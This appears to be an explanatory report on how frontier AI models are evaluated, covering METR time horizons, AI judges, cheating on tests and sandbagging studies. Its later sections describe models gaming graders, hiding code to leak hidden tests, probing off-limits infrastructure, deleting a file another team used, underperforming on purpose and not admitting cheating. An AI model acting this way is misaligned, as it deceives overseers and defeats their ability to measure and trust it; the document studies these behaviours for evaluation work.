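METR also included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation or scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on work that is hard to score, but are still weaker at it than at coding. Models also did worse than people on the philosophy task. According to a second-hand report, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, though it is unclear from that report how close the best designs came to being useful.

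The gap probably exists partly because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a program can check success automatically, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. As a result, models have improved fastest on the tasks that are easiest to score, and METR measures its horizons on those tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended ones.

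METR had already used some less tidy tests when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. METR (2026) reported in September that it gave the model an open-ended research task ending in a written report, a constrained contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and a test of conceptual argument. These results only supplemented its main evidence, which included Anthropic's information about the model and METR's knowledge of earlier trends. No single time horizon could have shown how much the model might speed up AI research.

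### Would a different analysis change the trend?

The most important assumption behind METR's curve is that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used results from 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, fitting one flexible curve shared by all the models.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes a few minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

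Nguyen and Fithian's estimates also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the simpler method did, on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These are mostly older models, so the correction matters more for the history of AI progress than for judging the latest release. A few of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals, but Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

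Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising in a nearly straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours. If there were another flat stretch between, say, 30 and 100 hours, a slightly better model could gain 70 hours of horizon almost at once. A steep stretch would make real progress look like a stall. Earlier work they cite also found only a weak link between human time and model success in some other areas, including video understanding and a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

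A second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined the human task times. METR's standard method treats each time as known, even if it comes from one person or an educated guess. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because when a task defeats some professionals, the times of those who succeed understate its difficulty.

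It makes sense that the doubling time holds up better, because if every task really took people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon would double and the time between doublings would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. ErnestScribbler describes one such error that can't be checked with the public data: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. Their fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and progress slower than it was. METR's March note suggests an error in the opposite direction, since noise in the human times seems to have inflated only the newest models' horizons.

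At a doubling time of 3.6 months, overstating a model's time horizon by a factor of two puts a forecast off by 3.6 months, which is tolerable for someone looking several years ahead. The same error matters much more to someone deciding whether to trust a particular model with two days of unsupervised work, because a model measured at two days may have a horizon of only one.

### Hours on a benchmark and hours at work

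Many people use METR's chart to forecast AI capabilities years ahead. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that such extrapolations greatly overstate what models can do in real jobs. He bases this on data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI.

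Naam finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports from its own work for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model expected by September 1, 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

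The 26.7 hours comes from Naam's conversion of Epoch Capabilities Index scores into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, and it is far above what METR found on its own tasks. METR's top figure in November was about 27 hours at *50%* success. With the two slopes in the table above, that would correspond to an 80% horizon of roughly 2.7 to 6.3 hours, or 13 to 31 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This calculation is rough because the slope on the new tasks may be different, but it suggests that the conversion accounts for much of the 133-fold gap and that a large gap would remain without it.

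Several differences between METR's tasks and office work could explain the rest. METR's times come from people who are new to the task, like a contractor on the first day. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code may need a small fraction of that time, so the same work would count as a much shorter task inside the company. METR's tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, while a real request may depend on what was said in last week's meeting. METR says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work.

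Standards of success also differ. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real changes to two large open-source projects and checked its code against the tests that the human programmers had written. The model often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. A benchmark that runs only the tests would count much of this code as a success, but a colleague reviewing it would send it back. The study covered only 18 tasks and one early-2025 model, so it can't show how large the effect is now.

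An "80% success" time horizon can mean different things. It can be the task length at which a model's success rate falls below 80% on tasks of *average difficulty*, or on *randomly chosen* tasks. The second horizon is shorter, because the hardest tasks of each length pull the success rate down. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimated the horizon of one model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, at about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second, a 22-fold difference with tasks from the same source. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. METR replied that its method is closer to the second definition and that it did not know why the 5-minute estimate was so low.

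Critics of Naam's essay have also pointed out that people at work sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver. An 80% success standard is very sensitive to this. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible at every task length, no model can have an 80% horizon.

Naam is still right in practice, because a manager who reads "27 hours" and hands a model three days of ordinary work will probably be disappointed. The internal figures are closer to what that manager needs, but they cover only two companies. Naam had little to use from Anthropic, which has released less detailed data and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

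Naam's claim about growth would matter more for forecasts, if it holds up. He says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Differences in context or grading can't easily explain that, because a constant gap between two measures leaves their growth rates the same. But at METR's rate, the horizon would double only a little more than once in four months. Showing that OpenAI's horizon had fallen behind would therefore require estimates for June and October that are accurate to well within a factor of two, and METR has struggled to reach that precision even with tasks it designed for the purpose.

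## Who can grade work that is hard to check?

A program can mark most of METR's coding tasks, but METR's staff had to read the evaluations that models designed and judge whether they were useful. That kind of marking is slow and gets harder as the work improves. A teacher can quickly spot the mistakes in a weak essay, but choosing between two excellent ones takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement.

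### What each grader can check

| Grader | What it can verify | Main cost | How it fails as the work improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A short final answer | Expert time to write and check the key | It rejects good answers that nobody expected, and errors in the key matter more |
| Automatic tests | What a program does in chosen cases | Programmers' time to write the tests | Capable models find loopholes, and working code may still be poor code |
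| Formal proof checker | Every logical step towards a stated theorem | Writing the whole argument in a formal language | The stated theorem may not be the intended one |
| AI judge | Almost any written work, with uneven accuracy | Little per answer, plus expert marks to measure its bias | It makes as many mistakes as the model it is judging |
| Expert panel | Usefulness, judgement and originality | Many hours of specialist time | Fewer people are qualified, and they disagree |

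Answer keys and automatic tests are cheap to run but narrow. A key usually gives no credit for "I don't know", so it rewards both knowledge and guessing. Automatic tests cover only what their writers thought to check, so code can pass them all and still fail a human review, as happened in METR's study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Experts can judge much more, but their evaluations are hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that European executives face, used human evaluators and concluded that they are the best way to assess open-ended work. It also concedes that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Once the original experts are no longer available, adding a newer model to the comparison means running the whole study again, which is a serious handicap when developers release new models every few weeks.

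An AI judge seems to solve both problems, because it can read an essay and work without breaks. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI graders, describes the basic version as a model that receives a piece of work and some context and returns a verdict. Developers already use such verdicts to compare models, filter training data and reward models during training. This saves human graders time, but it depends on the judge being able to recognise work better than its own.

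### When the judge is no better than the model

Suppose an AI judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and testers use its answers as the key. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 that the judge got wrong, for a total of 85. Model B gets the 80 right plus 15 that the judge got wrong, for a total of 95. But the key counts the judge's mistakes as correct answers. Model A makes 15 of the same mistakes and scores 95, while model B makes only 5 of them and scores 85, even though it is the better model.

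Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the ranking always reverses like this on yes-or-no questions if every tested model correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Real models don't fully meet this condition. Still, when the researchers used Llama 3 70B to grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the resulting ranking was badly out of order, although the judge answered 79% of the questions correctly.

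High agreement with experts, which people often cite in defense of AI judges, doesn't guarantee that the judges rank models correctly. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, agreement was 85%. At that rate, the judge's average score for a model can be up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, two models would need to differ by more than 30 points for us to be sure of their ranking, and leading models usually differ by only a few.

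The usual remedy is to have experts mark a small sample and use it to correct the judge. The judge marks a large set of answers, and experts mark a small set that the judge has also marked. The corrected score is

judge's average on the large set + average of (expert mark − judge's mark) on the small set

If the judge scores a model 6 points too high, the second term is about −6 and cancels the error. (The best version also gives some weight to the experts' plain average.) But the small set limits how precisely the correction can be estimated, so more verdicts from the judge eventually stop helping.

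How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can make the expert marks worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times their actual number. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is right no more often than the tested model. In that case the judge can at most double the effective number of expert marks, so a tester who would have needed 1,000 still needs at least 500, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

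For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge gives the right verdict on 900 of them. The judge makes as many mistakes as there are failures to find. In the best case, it catches all 100 failures but also flags 100 good answers, so half of its flags are false alarms. By the formula, ρ² is 0.44, and 500 expert marks are as informative as 900 would be without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 failures and raises 50 false alarms, the 500 marks are as informative as only about 620. If it approves everything, it is still right 90% of the time but adds no information.

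The proof assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong, that the tester picks answers at random, and that the correction method uses no information about how the judge's errors depend on the question. Its most important assumption is that judging the work is about as hard as doing it. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises in proportion, so a judge with a tenth as many mistakes could make each expert mark worth up to 20. A developer testing its strongest model usually has no stronger one to use as a judge, but it may be able to make the judging easier, such as by letting the judge run the code or look up the sources.

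In the experiments, the gain from using a judge was often much less than a factor of two. On MMLU, it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a plain verdict helped a little. Dorner and colleagues also cite earlier attempts at this kind of correction, where the gain rarely exceeded 50%. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of model.

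Choosing an LLM judge's questions carefully can work better than sampling them at random. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compares methods for finding the best items in a set using 120 queries to a cheap Llama judge. The simple method found half of them. Correcting for the judge's bias raised that to 61%, and also choosing the most informative comparisons raised it to 82%. The judge was inconsistent as well as biased, giving its less common verdict more than a fifth of the time on 43% of pairs.

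### Judges that gave every model the same mark

AI judges can also stop distinguishing between models because they give nearly everything top marks. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Preserving What Matters*, which covers their work choosing a model to write summaries at the software company ServiceNow. An AI judge scored eight models' summaries of 445 contracts. Every model's average score for not making things up rounded to 1.00 out of 1, and the best and worst averages were 0.002 apart. Five models tested on three public collections of papers, government reports and patents all averaged at least 9.97 out of 10.

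The models may have made up very little. The researchers had no independent human ranking to compare with the scores, so they couldn't show that the judge had missed real differences. They proposed a more structured method. A model first lists the facts, questions and named things in a document, then checks which of them each summary keeps. On the contracts, the summaries kept between 14% (GPT-4o) and 46% (GPT-4.1-mini) of the details about people, companies and other named things.

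That is a much wider spread, but the original judge's completeness score already put the eight models in almost the same order. It also put GPT-4.1-mini first and GPT-4o last, and the only clear disagreement was a swap between second and third place. The judge could still rank models by how much they left out, even though it no longer ranked them by how much they made up. Testers should therefore check each score separately before discarding a judge.

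Other results from the same study are harder to excuse. When models had to compress several related documents into 100 words, the judge's overall scores fell from above 9 to between 4.2 and 6.8, because it treated omitted details as evidence that the models had made things up. The model that broke the word limit most often got the highest score.

An AI judge becomes even less reliable when it grades systems that developers have built around it. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used an AI evaluator called Umbrela to reorder the results of search systems from a public competition. People agreed that this improved the results. But when Umbrela graded the reordered results, it scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1, while human assessors scored the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72.

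Researchers usually validate an AI judge by showing that it ranks existing systems as people do. Dietz and colleagues also warn that this is weak evidence that the judge would recognise a system better than the existing ones, and finding better systems is the main reason for testing.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Grading has become much easier in mathematics. People and models can write proofs in Lean, a programming language. A small program at its core checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. A reader can accept the result without following the argument, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

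In October 2026, an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, no method can do better than 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero, so the time would still grow exponentially. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

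Somebody still has to read the statement that Lean checked. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who formalised it and left out the word "primes" could prove it in a line, and Lean would accept the proof. A subtler problem is that a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean, where 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. For the 3-SAT result, readers need to confirm that the file defines the problem properly and counts computing time sensibly, because the theorem would be true but worthless if the definitions let a computer do unlimited work in one step.

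They should also have Lean list the axioms that the proof depends on, in case the author added one to make the proof work. These checks usually take far less effort than checking a long proof, because the definitions and the final statement are a small part of it. The checking program could also have a bug, but it is small, and people can run the proof through a separately written checker.

A correct proof may still have little practical use. A method can take less than exponential time on large enough problems and still be too slow for every problem anyone wants to solve. Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting, and a proof it accepts may not help mathematicians understand why the theorem is true, which is why the simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result matter.

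The same approach can check software if somebody writes down exactly what the program must do. For most other work, such as summarizing a contract, nobody knows how to formally define a good result.

### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Suppose a model is asked to write a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. The grader tests the program on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, of which only 2000 and 2024 are leap years. The model writes a program that answers "yes" for those two years and "no" for every other year. The program passes all four tests but gets 2028 wrong, because 2028 is also a leap year.

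This is cheating, also known as reward hacking, because the model got a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend. An honest attempt to solve the problem can also pass while being wrong. If the grader had left out 1900, a program that called every fourth year a leap year would have passed. Both programs would get the same perfect score, so telling them apart requires reading the code or testing more years.

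CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divides cheating into two types. In grader gaming, a model exploits a gap in the scoring, as with the leap-year program. In solution contamination, a model gets hold of the answer, for example by downloading a newer version of the software that already contains the bug fix. Internet access and the ability to run code make both types easier, but many realistic tasks require these tools.

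Testers then have to decide what to do with the results. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30.

| How the tester counts the 20 cheats | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As passes | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| As failures | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Left out | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |

The honest success rate is between 50% and 70%, since the model might have solved any number of the 20 tasks it cheated on if it had tried. Counting cheats as failures gives 50%, which suits someone who wants usable work but can be too low for a safety tester, who needs to know what the model could do. Leaving the cheats out gives 62.5%, which assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. If it cheats mostly on tasks that it finds hard, that figure is too high. The best option, if there is time, is to close the loophole and run the 20 tasks again.

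METR (2026) faced this choice in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

METR usually counts cheats as failures, which gave the model a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. That would put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When METR counted the cheats as passes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the cheats gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the latter being more than five years of full-time work. The interval is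 so wide partly because excluding the cheats left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test contributed very little to it because of a marking rule that would hardly have mattered for a model that rarely cheats.

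### How often do models cheat?

Every model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models must hack into a simulated system, within stated rules, to find a hidden string of characters. The models tried to cheat by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were off limits and probing the testing software for leaks. In one task that was impossible because of a setup error, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

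AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and suspects that training methods matter more than ability. But a capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to spot, so cheating at the same rate can do more damage.

Measured rates of cheating vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. CAISI searched old test records and found that cheating had produced a successful solution in at least 0.1% of the records for SWE-bench Verified and 0.3% for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. People confirmed each case, but the search may have missed others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which comes close to inviting them to cheat, and 33% cheated in the first round. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time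 after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A test of a single agent could therefore badly underestimate cheating in a team.

The broadest public comparison comes from the security company Gray Swan, which launched a tracker in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. These are some of the results:

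| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be luck, but the order near the top is much less certain. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than fooling a test. In one run, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A buyer may care more about that than about fooling a test, but the broader definition means that Gray Swan's 4.1% can't be compared directly with CAISI's 0.1%.

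All these figures depend on someone recognising a cheat, which is another grading problem. In AISI's tests, models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheat. AISI used an AI monitor to search the records and checked the monitor against cases that people had found, but it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

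*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by planting loopholes in ordinary programming tasks and automatically recording when a model uses one. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but a model's use of any other loophole can still go undetected.

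## How do testers know that a model did its best?

A poor test set-up can make a model's score too low, so testers try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They can never be sure they have succeeded, because someone may later find a better method, but they can check whether obvious improvements to the set-up still raise the score.

### From the prompt to further training

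In the test with 100 software bugs, the testers first write a prompt that explains what counts as a fix. Then they choose the model's tools and set how long it reasons before it acts. A model that can run the code can see its own mistakes, instead of having to get the fix right just by reading.

The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. Testers also choose how many attempts the model gets and whether it is told when an attempt fails. They set a computing budget, usually in tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts don't, but it requires access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or to a training service.

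A mistake in one choice can undo the benefit of the others. For example, a large budget helps little if the scaffold keeps discarding what the model has worked out.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carried forward only the notes the model chose to write. The other kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew too long.

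| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Someone who tested only the standard scaffold at the low setting would have reported 17.5% for a model that can score 98% at the same setting. Spending more doesn't guarantee better elicitation either, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

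OpenAI had found the cause in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra showed an even larger gap, and ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

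The standard scaffold is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. The higher score matters more to safety testers because users can turn on the same settings.

### How much the scaffold usually matters

Gaps this large are unusual. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three popular coding scaffolds, then repeated some runs unchanged to measure how much scores varied by chance. On 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and the median was also 13% when they reran the same scaffold.

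There were exceptions in both directions. The OpenCode scaffold trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, partly because it didn't continue responses that hit a length limit, but it led one of those scaffolds by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. A tester therefore can't pick the best scaffold once and use it for every model. Overall, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that the effects of changing the model span a range 5.2 times as wide as the effects of changing the scaffold.

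Other studies report bigger gains. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. In *Self-Harness* (2026), tuning the scaffold to a small Qwen model raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 18.0% to 36.7%. Tuning it to GLM-5, a stronger model, raised the score from 46.1% to 57.0%.

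These results are consistent with each other if most of the gain comes from replacing a poor scaffold with a decent one. Liu and Han compared finished products that their makers had already refined, which left less room for improvement. Even a developer's own product may suit a test badly, though. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model's estimated 50% time horizon was under an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold. The task sets differed slightly, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

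### Stronger models and larger budgets

Newer models need less help with easy tasks. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that stronger models' results generally varied less between scaffolds under a lenient pass mark, but not when only full marks counted. Newer models also tend to use fewer tokens on tasks they can already solve. But on harder tasks they can keep making progress long after an older model would be stuck, so a budget that was generous for the older model may run out before the newer one finishes.

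McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured this on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They raised the token limits, condensed long histories and let models submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the larger one on five of the benchmarks. Where the usual budget varies, the table uses the top of its range.

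| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two coding benchmarks rose little because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget was tiny, but a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The two oldest models levelled off early on those problems, while the later ones generally kept improving.

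Extra submissions also raised scores, but this gain is harder to interpret. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points without it. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if *any* submission was correct, so a model could get credit for one right answer among many wrong ones. This scoring is more realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't.

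Hacking tests also show how much a tester can miss by stopping early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its short hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model needed fewer than 30 million tokens to finish a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have concluded that no model could complete the attack, while an attacker willing to pay for more tokens could have discovered that some models can.

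A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so it also lowers time horizons. The best models' horizon at 80% success on AISI's hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The growth trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so a low limit can make progress look slower as well as making each model look weaker.

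Testers can check whether the budget limited a model's score by plotting the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score understates what the model can do. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. A flat curve shows that a larger budget doesn't help, but a different scaffold might still raise the score.

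### When a model underperforms on purpose

A model sandbags when it can do the task on a test but deliberately gives a worse answer because of the situation it is in. A model that runs out of tokens or misunderstands the question isn't sandbagging, and neither is one that openly refuses to help with a weapon. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad et al., 2026) distinguishes sandbagging that researchers create on purpose from sandbagging that arises from what a model has learned. It cites controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed without being told to.

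Sandbagging is hard to detect because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. The score alone can reveal it only when it is far below what guessing would produce. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. Someone who gets only 8 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Neuropsychologists use this idea to identify patients who fake memory problems. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried it on small language models told to underperform, but the models didn't avoid correct answers as expected.

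### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether skilled people could catch sandbagging models. One team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a weaker model unless a secret trigger was present. The trigger restored their performance, which showed they still had the ability. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises.

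The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were not sandbagging. To make the game harder, the team gave Baobab and Maple strange habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. A second team then had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had made them.

In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which look inside a model for patterns associated with deception, but they couldn't train the models. They judged only Oak correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and they wrote that Cedar was the only one that should be deployed. (Taylor and colleagues think the testers probably exaggerated their confidence, because the rules required at least 90% to win.)

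Cedar, which was sandbagging, fooled the testers because its mistakes looked like those of a real weaker model. The honest models' habits also looked deceptive. The testers had expected a sandbagging model to improve sharply with the right prompt, but honest models often improved just as much, even with prompts unrelated to the task. Probes flagged Cedar, but they also flagged harmless double negatives, so the testers didn't rely on them.

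The testers' most revealing mistake was about a model called Yew. It was a copy of the small model they were using as a trusted reference, but it had been padded to look larger. Because they expected a large model to do better, they concluded with 95% confidence that Yew was hiding some of its ability.

In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Their best method was to train a model on one correct worked example of a task and see how much its score rose. A single example usually can't teach a model much, so a big jump suggests that it already had the ability. Cedar's scores jumped across many tasks, and the testers correctly judged that it had been holding back. They also correctly judged that Maple had not. But they had no time to train Oak on the hacking exercises, and their confidence in their verdict on Oak was below the level needed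 to win, so they finished with two of the five right.

This training can add to a model's performance as well as recover what the model was hiding. Later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, although the trigger raised it by only 13. The training also raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 points on science questions. At noughts and crosses, the opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could copy the moves in the example, and most models' scores rose to nearly 100%.

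One-example training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it may be enough for a safety tester, who mainly needs to know what the model can do. Someone deciding whether to trust the model would also want to know why it scored badly before.

Taylor and colleagues built these models to underperform, and one team was trying to fool the other. So the game shows that competent testers can miss hidden ability, but not whether ordinary models sandbag, or how often. An ordinary model that sandbagged might be easier to catch, because it could reveal its plan in its written reasoning, or harder to catch if it adapted to the testers' methods. In an easier trial game, with less carefully prepared models, the testers caught one of two sandbagging models and made no false accusations.

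### Recovering hidden ability

Researchers have since tried to recover hidden ability by changing what happens inside a model. Niyigaba and colleagues told four openly available models to answer correctly, then gave them an incentive to answer wrongly. They compared the activity of the models' attention heads, which move information between parts of a text, in the two cases. Then they switched off a small share of the heads whose links to related heads had weakened most.

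Switching off these heads recovered more of the missing performance than switching off an equal number of randomly chosen heads, in all 16 combinations of model and method that the researchers tried. It lowered performance by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. But the researchers knew which condition was honest because they had written the instructions. Someone testing an unfamiliar model may not have an honest version to compare it with.

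The method also requires access to the model's internals. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its recovery method works only with access to the weights, and that fine-tuning can already bring out hidden ability when testers have that access. But further training doesn't always work. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes purpose-built reasoning models that successfully resisted reinforcement learning intended to bring out their abilities.

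### METR's evidence on GPT-5

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 for a 2025 report on risks from autonomous AI. According to OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its abilities. The results fitted the trend from earlier models. METR also found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved. After classifying the failures, it was confident that they reflected real limits on the model's abilities.

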